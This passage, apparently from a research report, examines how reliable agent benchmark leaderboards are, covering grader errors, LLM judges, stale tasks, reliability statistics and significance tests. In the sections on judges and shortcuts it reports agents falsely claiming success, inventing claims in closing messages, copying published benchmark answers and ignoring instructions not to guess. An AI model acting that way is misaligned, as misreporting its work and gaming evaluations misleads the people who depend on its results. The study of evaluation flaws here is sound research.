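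The auditors did not always agree about what counts as a wrong verdict. On the 104 attempts that all four auditors reviewed, Claude found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one group of people found 20.2% wrong. Those attempts include the hardest cases, so the disagreement would be smaller in an ordinary sample, but the published interval does not account for it at all. The auditors' findings also depended on the evidence they had. GPT-5.5 found 14 wrongly rejected successes with the screenshots and only eight without them.

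Dong and colleagues did not examine any recorded successes, so their audit cannot show how often graders pass failed attempts. Without that rate, we cannot tell from the audit whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

The figure of 15.3% also does not apply to today's leading systems, because most of the audited web attempts came from models of the GPT-4o generation. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, they make up a twelfth of the failures of a system that passes 40% of the tasks, but nearly a third of the failures of one that passes 83%. The share of wrong verdicts among the leading systems' fewer failures could therefore be considerably higher.

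### Faults in OSWorld's tasks

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks in OSWorld after the benchmark's 2025 repair. One reviewer went through all 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample. They concluded that about 10% have errors serious enough to make them invalid. That is about 36 tasks, whereas a 2-point lead is a difference of about 7.

Some of the errors are simple, such as a price calculation whose stored answer is 24.93 when the reviewers got 25.27. Other graders require more than the instruction does. In one task, the user asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the script also requires noon on both days. An agent that chooses ten o'clock fails, even though it followed the instruction as well as one that passed because it happened to choose noon.

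Graders can also be too lenient. In a task where the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%, the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

About 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. The benchmark's graders check the final state of the machine, so this is within the rules. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets with code. One system may therefore lead another on OSWorld because it programs better, even if both handle windows and menus equally well. This is a particular concern when one entry can run code and its neighbour in the ranking cannot, as with Pointer Agent and Claude Opus 5.

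### What the repairs changed

Both OSWorld and WebArena have had major repairs. About ten people at XLANG Lab spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems to produce OSWorld-Verified, although the team had put over 400 hours into checks before the original release.

Many of the fixes made graders accept more than one correct result. One task is to join two data files, but its instructions do not mention the header rows, so the grader now accepts every reasonable way of handling them. Another is to double-space two paragraphs, and the grader now accepts either spacing for the blank line between them. The benchmark's designers had also marked some tasks as impossible because they had not thought of a solution, so an agent that found one would have failed. For example, an agent could change a code editor's background by installing an extension.

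XLANG Lab writes that it mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI, however, found that the July 2025 release had altered most instructions, and that the team had changed another 10% or so since then. These changes probably improved the benchmark, but they make entries from different months harder to compare. A newer system may have a small lead because it was tested on a repaired task, while its rival was tested on the broken version.

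Many errors also remained after the repair. The OSWorld attempts in the July 2026 audit came from the repaired version, and 10 of the 57 verdicts on them were wrong.

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks in the original benchmark. One task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The original grader accepted only the park's name, so an agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed.

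*WebArena Verified*, ServiceNow's repaired version of WebArena, makes agents put each part of an answer in a labelled field. In ServiceNow's example, the answer to a task is two airports in New York, and the agent has to return the name, state and zip code of each, along with a code reporting whether it succeeded. The repaired version also no longer uses LLM judges, and for tasks that change something on a site, it checks the site's stored data.

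Some of the new graders check for a particular browser request, which does not suit every system. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that can use a site's programming interface and so may never send that request. Its evaluation covers 581 tasks and combines the revised instructions with WebArena's older checks on results. *Web$hell* (2026) uses the new graders on 789 tasks, because the researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require. A system's score on the full set could vary by 2.8 points, depending on how many of those 23 it would have passed. *Surfer 2* relies partly on a vote among five LLM judges, as described earlier. The three papers' results therefore come from different tests, even if they are listed together under the name WebArena.

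Human review can find problems even in a small set of tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) examines a subset of 165 WebArena tasks that researchers often use to save time, and reports a consistent gap between measured performance and what the reviewers observed.

### Stale tasks and blocked sites

Benchmarks on live websites also go out of date even if nobody edits them. Before building Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues checked 650 random tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Yuan and colleagues cite a slower rate from another project, WebCanvas, in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year.

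If 12% of tasks expire each year, a benchmark of 300 tasks would lose about three a month. A system tested two months after its rival could lose up to 2 points on six expired tasks that the rival had a chance to pass. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers promise to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the benchmark usable, but the later system still faces a slightly different test.

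About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data as well. In one of them, the agent looks for a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, and the grading script checks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code. If the site were redesigned, even an agent that found the right hotel would fail. Another task required an export button that an internet speed test site later removed.

A task that no system can complete lowers every score and narrows the gaps between systems but doesn't change their order. Sites that block access are more likely to affect a ranking because they may block only some systems. XLANG Lab found sites that refused certain network addresses, restricted access by country or showed CAPTCHAs to suspected bots. It added support for proxies, which route traffic through another address, and moved some tasks to sites with fewer defences. For AssistantBench, Lù and colleagues replaced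 the default search page because it blocked automated browsers, but one of the failures in the July 2026 audit began with an error from the replacement.

Researchers can apply the faults they add on purpose equally to every system, but these obstacles may affect some systems more than others. A company that runs its agent in its own remote browser may get past obstacles that stop an agent running on a university's servers. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit and revision of that benchmark, also found that ambiguous tasks and differences in how teams ran them made results hard to compare.

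### What clearer instructions do to the gaps

A valid instruction can still be ambiguous. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" on several slides left, right or centre. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes are grouped together. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning correctly.

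Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues added the graders' requirements to OSWorld's instructions, and GPT-5 gained far more than the other two models. Making models guess those requirements can therefore affect a comparison substantially.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 10.5 |
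| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 4.7 |

Clarification recovered about a quarter of GPT-5's failures and about a tenth of each other model's. Claude's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-5's lead over Kimi grew from 6.8 to 12.6, but the order stayed the same.

Claude may already have been better at guessing what the graders would accept, in which case more than half of its original lead over GPT-5 had little to do with operating a computer. However, GPT-5 wrote the clarifications, and their phrasing may have suited it best. Repeating the experiment with clarifications written by another model would help separate the two explanations.

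Guessing what a user means is a useful skill, so a benchmark can reasonably test it. But the grader then has to accept every sensible interpretation. Otherwise, agents score higher for agreeing with the person who wrote the grading script.

### How accurate LLM judges are

An LLM judge can accept a correct answer in any wording, and it needs no new script for each task. To measure how often such judges are right, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four models on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled each attempt as a success or failure and noted side effects and pointless repetition. When a second expert labelled one model's WebArena attempts, the two labels matched on success or failure 89.3% of the time.

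The team then compared the experts' labels with the results from 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules. Precision is the share of a grader's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
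| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, shown the final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |

No LLM judge reached 70% precision, so the experts rated more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed as failures. The benchmarks' rules had a lower error rate, 16% of the attempts they passed, but they missed almost half of the successes. The 16% figure is evidence about recorded successes that the July 2026 audit could not provide.

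These figures determine how far a grader inflates or deflates the overall success rate. The attempts that both grader and experts pass equal precision times the grader's passes, and also recall times the experts' passes. Hence

grader's success rate / experts' success rate = recall / precision.

The rules give a success rate about two thirds as high as experts would (0.559/0.838, or 0.67). The GPT-4o judge gives a success rate about a fifth too high (0.831/0.698, or 1.19).

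Many of the judges' mistakes came from relying on the agent's claims. In one case, a user wanted the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and reported that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the basket, but the judge described it as purchased.

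Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to reduce such mistakes. It lists the requirements in the instruction, then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score above a threshold. It uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the agent's actions to judge whether the agent completed the task. It does not use the agent's closing message because those messages often contain invented claims.

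The team tested WebJudge against human labels for six agents. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, as mentioned earlier, and its success rates differed from the human ones by 3.8 points on average. On 300 tasks, that means about 45 wrong verdicts, perhaps 28 in one direction and 17 in the other, so most of the errors cancel in the total. WebJudge ranked the agents much as people did. But 3.8 points is larger than many leaderboard leads, so the ranking of two close systems depends on whether WebJudge makes similar errors on both.

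Developers had reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager, but the best human-checked result in this test was Operator's 61.3%. Stricter grading explains only part of the difference, because the new tasks were also harder and the agents were told to avoid Google Search. SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, did at least as well as every newer agent except Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7.

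Judges also disagree with one another. Zunic describes a test in which Browser Use had eleven LLM judges grade the same 104 finished attempts. The strictest passed 62.5% and the most lenient 83.7%, a difference of 22 attempts. The judges unanimously passed 48 attempts and unanimously failed nine. The outcomes of the other 47 (45%) depended on the judge.

In one of the disputed tasks, the agent had to open a recommended discussion space and report how many followers a top contributor had. The list of recommended spaces required a login, so the agent chose a public space and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the attempt and six failed it. They agreed about what had happened and differed only on whether the public space was an acceptable substitute for a recommended one.

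Browser Use now has its judge give a score from 0 to 100 and takes the median of three scores. When the company ran one judge four times and varied a setting that should not have mattered, pass-or-fail totals differed by 20 points and average scores by half a point. A median is steadier, but it discards the verdict of a judge that alone finds a real mistake. Zunic accepts this drawback and says the method makes the judge consistent without making it correct.

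With graded scores, the ranking can also depend on how the scores are combined. In one of the company's comparisons, Anthropic's Opus beat xAI's Grok on 44 tasks by an average of 12.3 points, and Grok beat Opus on 28 tasks by an average of 26.7, so Grok had the higher average score despite winning fewer tasks. Zunic trusts the count of wins, arguing that a very large gap on one task is nearly always a judging error. If some of those gaps were real failures by Opus, the average would be the better guide.

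### When grader error changes a ranking

A grader can be badly wrong and still rank systems correctly. Let *t* be a system's true success rate, *f* the share of its successes that the grader wrongly rejects, and *g* the share of its failures that the grader wrongly accepts. The measured rate is then

*t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*g* = *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*t*.

If a grader rejects a fraction *f* of successes and accepts a fraction *g* of failures, and both fractions are the same for two systems, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. The systems stay in the same order as long as *f* + *g* is less than 1. For example, if the true success rates are 60% and 58%, and the grader rejects 15% of successes and accepts 5% of failures for both systems, the measured rates are 53.0% and 51.4%, a gap of 1.6 points instead of 2. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.6 times as many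 tasks, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap.

A grader can reverse the order of two systems if its error rates differ between them. If it accepts no failures but rejects 15% of the better system's successes and only 5% of the other's, the better system can score lower.

| | True rate | Successes wrongly rejected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 15% | 60% × 0.85 = 51.0% |
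| System B | 58% | 5% | 58% × 0.95 = 55.1% |

System B now appears to lead by 4.1 points, but a much smaller imbalance in the grader's errors would have reversed the ranking. If the grader rejects 5% of B's successes, A falls behind once the grader rejects more than 8.2% of A's. Wrong acceptances can also reverse the ranking. If the grader makes no mistakes about A but accepts 5% of B's failures, B scores 60.1% and narrowly passes A.

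Errors this unequal occur in practice, even when every system has the same grader. On the WebArena tasks in *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues report these success rates for the same attempts:

| Model | Experts | WebArena's rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

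The experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic graders put Qwen ahead. The percentages for these two models correspond to 78 tasks. The rules passed 20 of GPT-4o's attempts, 39% fewer than the 33 the experts passed. For Qwen, they passed 23, 12% fewer than the experts' 26. The LLM judge reversed the order by passing too many of Qwen's attempts, 41 against 39 of GPT-4o's, so it evidently did not favour the agent built on its own model.

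Claude came first and Llama last under all three graders. With only 78 tasks, the experts' 9-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen could be due to chance, so it may not show which model would do better on new tasks. The reversal doesn't depend on how the models would do on new tasks, because all three graders assessed the same finished attempts.

When a grader's error rate differs between agents, the cause is often the agents' style. A grader that requires an exact phrase penalises an agent that answers in full sentences, and a judge that relies on the agent's own account rewards one that overstates its success. A harness can introduce the same bias by telling the model to explain itself or to reply in a few words. Tuning a system to one grader could therefore raise its score by several points without making it any better at the tasks.

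### Successes by unintended means

Even when the grader is right, a success can be misleading if the agent reached the answer in a way the benchmark was not meant to reward. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of their leaderboard's runs, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's published answers online. Because there are only 33 questions, one such answer can add up to 3 points to a system's score.

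Some agents also did better by guessing from common patterns than by doing the search. A system that obeys the instruction not to guess can therefore rank below one that ignores it. OSWorld's reference files are public too, although Epoch AI knew of no model that had used them to cheat.

These shortcuts are much more common on some benchmarks than on others. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records from coding, research and browsing benchmarks. It counted a case only if the benchmark had exposed a shortcut or had a fault in its scoring, and the record showed that the agent received undeserved credit as a result. The share of such cases ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on a set of science problems, where agents mostly found and copied published solutions. On the only browsing benchmark, an internal Tencent set, it was 3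 of 300 (1.0%).

The larger figures are little evidence about browser agents, and for some of the coding benchmarks the team had deliberately selected suspicious records. The browsing figure, 3 cases in 300, is also uncertain. When Shao and colleagues compared their automated method with human labels on 53 of the science records, it caught 76% of the cases that people had identified. The Wilson interval for the browsing figure runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Shortcuts at the bottom of that range would hardly affect a comparison, but at the top they could account for a whole 2-point lead if only one of the two systems used them.

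## Statistical analyses of whole leaderboards

Most of the experiments described so far change one thing at a time, such as the harness or the grader. Generalizability theory instead uses a table of results from many models, harnesses and tasks to estimate how much each contributes to the differences between scores. Evaluators can then calculate how stable a ranking would be with new tasks or in another harness.

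### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced the theory in 1963, and exam designers still use it. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, apply it to a clinical exam in which examiners watch students deal with simulated patients. A student's mark depends on skill, but also on which examiners, patients and cases the student happened to get. The theory calls these conditions facets. A student's universe score is the average mark they would get over all the examiners, patients and cases that could have been in the exam. Nobody can observe this score, so reliability describes how closely actual marks follow it.

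On a leaderboard, the models take the place of the students, and the tasks and harnesses are the facets. Results vary because some models and harnesses are better than others and some tasks are easier. They also vary because of interactions, where a combination does better or worse than expected from its parts. GPT-5 solved 31 fewer tasks with Browser-Use than with SeeAct, and this drop is mostly an interaction, since the two harnesses have similar averages.

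Whether an interaction is signal or error depends on the claim. For example, a model's good fit with one harness is error in a ranking of models but signal in a ranking of systems. The table shows how each source of variance counts, with made-up variances for a worked example.

| Source of variance | Made-up variance | When ranking models | When ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, V(M) | 1 | signal | signal |
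| Harness, V(H) | 1 | no effect | signal |
| Model with harness, V(MH) | 2 | error | signal |
| Task, V(T) | 30 | no effect | no effect |
| Model with task, V(MT) | 10 | error | error |
| Harness with task, V(HT) | 20 | no effect | error |
| All three together, plus luck, V(MHT) | 20 | error | error |

The sources marked "no effect" raise or lower every competitor's score equally, so they cancel out, as in a paired comparison. This requires the competitors to attempt the same tasks and, in a ranking of models, to use the same harnesses.

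Rank reliability is the signal variance divided by the sum of signal and error. Averaging over *n* tasks divides the task-related errors by *n*, and averaging over *h* harnesses divides the harness-related errors by *h*. For models, this gives

model reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MH)/*h* + V(MT)/*n* + V(MHT)/(*hn*)].

For systems, let S = V(M) + V(H) + V(MH). Then

system reliability = S / [S + (V(MT) + V(HT) + V(MHT))/*n*].

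With 100 tasks and one harness, the made-up variances give a model reliability of 1/(1 + 2 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30 and a system reliability of 4/(4 + 0.5) = 0.89. The same results can therefore be reliable for ranking systems but unreliable for ranking models. Increasing the number of tasks to 1,000 would raise model reliability only to 0.33. Running the original 100 tasks in a second harness as well would raise it to 0.45 and take a fifth as many attempts as the 1,000-task run.

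A third formula measures whether two harnesses, given the same models and tasks, put the models in the same order:

agreement between harnesses = [V(M) + V(MT)/*n*] / [V(M) + V(MT)/*n* + V(MH) + V(MHT)/*n*].

In the example, it is 1.1/3.3 = 0.33.

These formulas don't apply to claims about the score itself, such as "this model completes 80% of tasks". For such claims, the sources marked "no effect" also cause error, because an easy set of tasks can lift every model above the threshold. Tavakol and Brennan call this absolute error, as opposed to the relative error that affects rankings.

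### The same leaderboard, ranked two ways

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to 29,923 attempts from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. These cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Another 936 attempts from a second collection serve as a check.

Each attempt is a pass or a fail, so Hardy and colleagues modelled the log-odds of passing, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as a sum of effects for the task, the model, the harness and each pair of these. Their Bayesian method starts from broad assumptions about how large each variance might be and uses the data to produce thousands of plausible sets of values. The reliabilities below are medians over those sets.

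The last column converts each reliability into the chance that a leaderboard with one harness puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. For normally distributed effects, this chance is ½ + arcsin(√reliability)/π, so a reliability of 0 corresponds to 50%.

| Benchmark | System reliability | Model reliability | Model reliability with unlimited tasks | Random pair of models in the right order |
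|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 87% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 86% |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 79% |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 76% |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 71% |
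| GAIA (web research and tools) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 69% |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 64% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 63% |

The three benchmarks that involve the web have the lowest model reliabilities. Online-Mind2Web has the lowest of all despite having 300 tasks, more than any of the others except USACO. It also has the lowest agreement between harnesses, 0.151, compared with 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard.

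### Why more tasks would not fix Online-Mind2Web

As the number of tasks grows, every term divided by *n* in the formula for model reliability shrinks towards zero. What remains is a ceiling:

V(M) / [V(M) + V(MH)/*h*].

The published figures for Online-Mind2Web match the formulas with one harness. If V(M) is set to 1, a ceiling of 0.153 means that 1/(1 + V(MH)) = 0.153, so V(MH) is about 5.5. The interaction between model and harness is therefore more than five times as large as the lasting differences between models. The current reliability of 0.148 implies a total error of 5.8. Only about 0.2 of that comes from the terms that more tasks would reduce, so doubling the benchmark to 600 tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.150.

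Adding harnesses would help far more, because almost all of the error is divided by the number of harnesses, *h*. By the same estimates, averaging each model's score over two harnesses would give a reliability of about 0.26, and averaging over six would give 0.51. Reaching 0.75 would take about 17 harnesses.

The raw scores support the main finding. Ten models ran in both SeeAct and Browser-Use, and the correlation between their two sets of scores is only 0.07. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which models accounted for 53% of the variance in the same twenty scores, because that calculation used each model's average over the two harnesses. An average of two scores still contains half the interaction variance. The ten averages have a variance of 23.8 (in squared percentage points), of which interaction and luck would produce about 20.9, leaving about 2.9 for differences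 that would carry over to a new harness.

The earlier 53% describes how these models compare across SeeAct and Browser-Use, so people who plan to use one of those two harnesses can rely on it more than people who plan to use a third.

### Why reliable systems can still be tied

Online-Mind2Web's system reliability of 0.974 compares the error with the spread of scores across all systems, so it can be high even if the benchmark can't reliably rank two systems with close scores. The twenty scores range widely, from 18.3% for o4-mini in Browser-Use to 42.3% for GPT-5 in SeeAct, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points and a variance of 42.8.

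A reliability of 0.974 implies that error makes up 2.6% of that variance. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the gap between two scores has a standard error of 1.5 points. When twenty scores are spread over 24 points, neighbouring scores are on average 1.3 points apart. So typical neighbours are less than one standard error apart, even though the ranking as a whole is highly reliable.

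The true error is probably larger. Hardy and colleagues calculated reliability on the log-odds scale and warn that it does not convert directly into percentages. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of a gap here is about 2.7 points, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.91. The average gap between neighbouring systems is then only half a standard error.

The problem is clearer among the top five of these scores, which lie between 39.0% and 42.3%, with a variance of only 1.8. Even with the smaller error estimate, their reliability would be about 0.4. With the larger one, chance alone would produce more variance than the five scores show. Hardy and colleagues also point out that reliability falls when models are closely matched, however good the benchmark is.

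They also calculated, for each pair of models, how often one ranked above the other in the plausible sets of values. For many pairs of neighbouring models, this probability was near one half, so the data barely favoured either order. The calculation ranked the models themselves, after separating out the effects of harnesses, and used all nine benchmarks.

Two rankings can also correlate highly even when many models change places. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks from each benchmark and ranked the 54 models again. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but models moved four places on average, and a different model came first about one time in six.

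### How much two harnesses can tell

The estimates for Online-Mind2Web are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for agreement between harnesses of 0.004 to 0.577. At the lower end, the interaction between model and harness would be about 250 times as large as the differences between models, and a ranking from one harness would be of almost no use for predicting the ranking from another. At the upper end, the interaction would be somewhat smaller than those differences, and the harnesses would agree moderately well.

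The data do not support a much better analysis. Only 13 models ran on Online-Mind2Web, three of them in just one harness. SeeAct and Browser-Use are a tiny, non-random sample of the possible harnesses, and two harnesses that both read the page's structure might agree more closely than these do.

With so few harnesses, the Bayesian method's starting assumptions also affect the answer. Using their main method, Hardy and colleagues attribute 8.5% of the variance on Online-Mind2Web to overall differences between harnesses, although the ten models' average in SeeAct differs by only about a point from their average in Browser-Use. Two methods without such assumptions estimate this share at zero. System reliability includes this variance as signal, but removing it would lower reliability by only about 0.03.

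The finding about models seems more robust. Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances with five methods, and the variance from the interaction between model and harness was always 1.7 to 9 times the variance from lasting differences between models. The reliability could therefore be quite different from 0.148, but under all five methods, the fit between model and harness appears to matter more on this benchmark than the model alone.

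Luck is harder to isolate because most systems attempted each task only once. If GPT-5 fails a task in Browser-Use, that pairing of model and harness may be bad at the task, or the attempt may have failed by chance. The formulas include both in V(MHT). This does not affect the published reliabilities, since both count as error, but repeated runs would reduce only the error due to luck.

A disturbance that lasts for a whole run is worse. If a website blocked one system for a day, many of that system's tasks would fail together, and in the analysis this would look like a poor fit between model and harness. Repeating the run on another day would reveal the error. Until someone does this, part of the large interaction on Online-Mind2Web could be due to when the runs took place.

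The τ-bench data include results from the contaminated few-shot harness that Kapoor and colleagues discarded. This can't affect the figures for Online-Mind2Web, because Hardy and colleagues analysed each benchmark separately, but it may affect the analysis that combines all nine benchmarks.

Estimates of reliability can still be imprecise with more harnesses if there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to safety tests of six models in four harnesses on four benchmarks, with nearly every combination tested. The estimated reliability of the model ranking is 0.25, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.88. Leaving out one benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and restoring excluded data lowers it to 0.00.

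### Pooling benchmarks

Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks can make a ranking of models across many kinds of work much more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that model reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine.

The reason is that a model can be especially good at one benchmark, either in general or in a particular harness. More tasks from that benchmark would measure the same advantage again, while other benchmarks average it out. Let V(BM) be the variance from models suiting particular benchmarks, and V(BMH) the variance from this fit changing with the harness. With one harness and *b* benchmarks, the error is

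V(MH) + [V(BM) + V(BMH)]/*b* + a remainder that depends only on the total number of tasks.

The published estimates are about 0.61 for V(M), 0.13 for V(MH), 0.27 for V(BM) and 0.30 for V(BMH). With 270 tasks in total, the remainder is about 0.02. V(BM) and V(BMH) sum to 0.57, so if all the tasks come from one benchmark, the reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.13 + 0.57 + 0.02) = 0.46. If they come from nine benchmarks of 30 tasks each, the 0.57 is divided by nine, which gives 0.06, and the reliability rises to 0.61/0.82 = 0.74. Both results are close to the published projections.

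Pooling can also save money. The full set of results cost over $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

However, these gains apply to claims about agent work in general. Someone who cares only about browser work wants to know which models are especially good at it, so for them much of V(BM) is signal. Adding coding and science benchmarks would average out those differences. The rise from 0.44 to 0.75 therefore does not mean that pooling would make a ranking of models on browser work more reliable.

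The pooled ranking also agrees only moderately with the Online-Mind2Web ranking. Hardy and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.35 between the two. This statistic is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about two thirds of pairs had the same order. The pooled ranking also depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers. Removing it lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

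When Hardy and colleagues tested the pooled ranking against four outside benchmarks, its average τ was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores. This is encouraging, although each comparison had only 6 to 20 models and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark. The four benchmarks cover calling software functions, working in a terminal, repairing code and customer service, but not browsing.

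A better approach for browser work would be to pool browser benchmarks and run each in several harnesses. Nobody has estimated how reliable that would be, and it is hard to judge from existing data. The order of models on Online-Mind2Web is almost uncorrelated with their order on AssistantBench (τ = −0.06) or GAIA (τ = 0.03), and is closer to their order on software repair (τ = 0.42).

There may still be a general skill at web tasks. Two unreliable rankings can't be expected to agree closely even if they measure the same ability. The highest expected correlation between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is √(0.148 × 0.182) = 0.16 for Online-Mind2Web and AssistantBench. With so few models, the observed correlation could easily be near zero even if both benchmarks measure a shared ability. The benchmarks may also require different skills, since Online-Mind2Web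 mostly tests operating websites and AssistantBench tests finding answers across several pages.

### Where luck is more than half the variance

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that luck played a much larger part. They tested 432 configurations of an agent, varying the information it received, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and its model. Every configuration attempted each of four tasks five times, for 8,640 runs. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The share was about 61% among all completed runs, including those that did little better than a trivial answer.

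The agents in this study wrote code to run specialist scientific models rather than operating websites. Their tasks included estimating the distance of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA molecules fold. Runs lasted up to 20 minutes, and one early mistake, such as preparing the images wrongly, could spoil the result. The scores were continuous and measured how far the agent closed the gap between the language model alone and the specialist model. The figure of 54% combines the three tasks on which the specialist model was better.

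The 54% figure describes results on single tasks, while a leaderboard averages over many, which is the main reason it looks so different from a system reliability of 0.974. Suppose luck made up 54% of the variance on each of 300 similar tasks, and the other 46% came from configurations that were consistently better or worse. Averaging would divide the variance due to luck by 300, from 54 to 0.18, and leave the 46 unchanged, so luck would account for only 0.4% of the variance in overall scores.

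That calculation is too optimistic for a real benchmark because a configuration that is good at one task may be poor at another. Wiedmann and colleagues found large differences even among their own tasks. Repeated runs agreed closely when the agent classified DNA sequences, but when it estimated the distance of galaxies, more than half of the completed runs failed to clearly beat a trivial answer. Better information about the task improved the agent most when it used the Qwen models in the main experiment, but more time helped most when it used Claude Sonnet 5.

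## How evaluators test a claimed lead

Rank reliability describes a whole leaderboard, but most published claims compare only two entries. To test such a claim, an evaluator has to establish what the two scores measure, then work out how often equally good systems would score that far apart. Outsiders can do much of this for three published leads using public pages.

### A lead of seven tasks

At the top of the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 in SeeAct passed 127 of 300 tasks (42.33%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use passed 120 (40.00%). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, suits paired pass-or-fail results like these. It uses only the discordant tasks, and if the systems are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss. If the first system wins *b* of them and the second wins *c*, the test statistic is

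χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*),

and it exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons between equally good systems.

Here *b* − *c* is 7, so the numerator is 49, and the lead is significant only if there are 12 or fewer discordant tasks. A difference of 7 requires an odd total, so the limit is 11, split nine to two. The chi-square form is an approximation that works poorly with so few tasks. The exact form treats each discordant task as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability directly. In 11 tosses, the chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to two is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55)/2¹¹, or 0.065, which is above the 5% threshold. In nine tosses, the chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039. Under the exact test, the lead is therefore significant only if there are nine or fewer discordant tasks.

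| Discordant tasks | Split | *p*, chi-square form | *p*, exact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 to 0 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 9 to 2 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| 13 | 10 to 3 | 0.052 | 0.092 |
| 51 | 29 to 22 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The bottom row corresponds to 17% of the tasks, about the share whose outcome changed when GPT-5 mini repeated the *ComponentBench* tasks in Pixel mode. GPT-5's lead would be significant only if the two systems, which each fail more than half the tasks, disagreed on fewer than 4% of them. *ComponentBench* ran eight systems twice, and only one, which passed 95% of its tasks, had so few outcomes change between runs. The lead is therefore almost certainly not significant. Anyone can check this using the encrypted records of each run, which the leaderboard provides with instructions for decrypting them.

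McNemar's test is somewhat too strict for a claim about these 300 tasks alone. If GPT-5 always passes a task and Claude always fails it, the result involves no luck, but the test still treats it as equally likely to have gone either way. Only repeated runs can separate such tasks from those where the outcome depends on chance.

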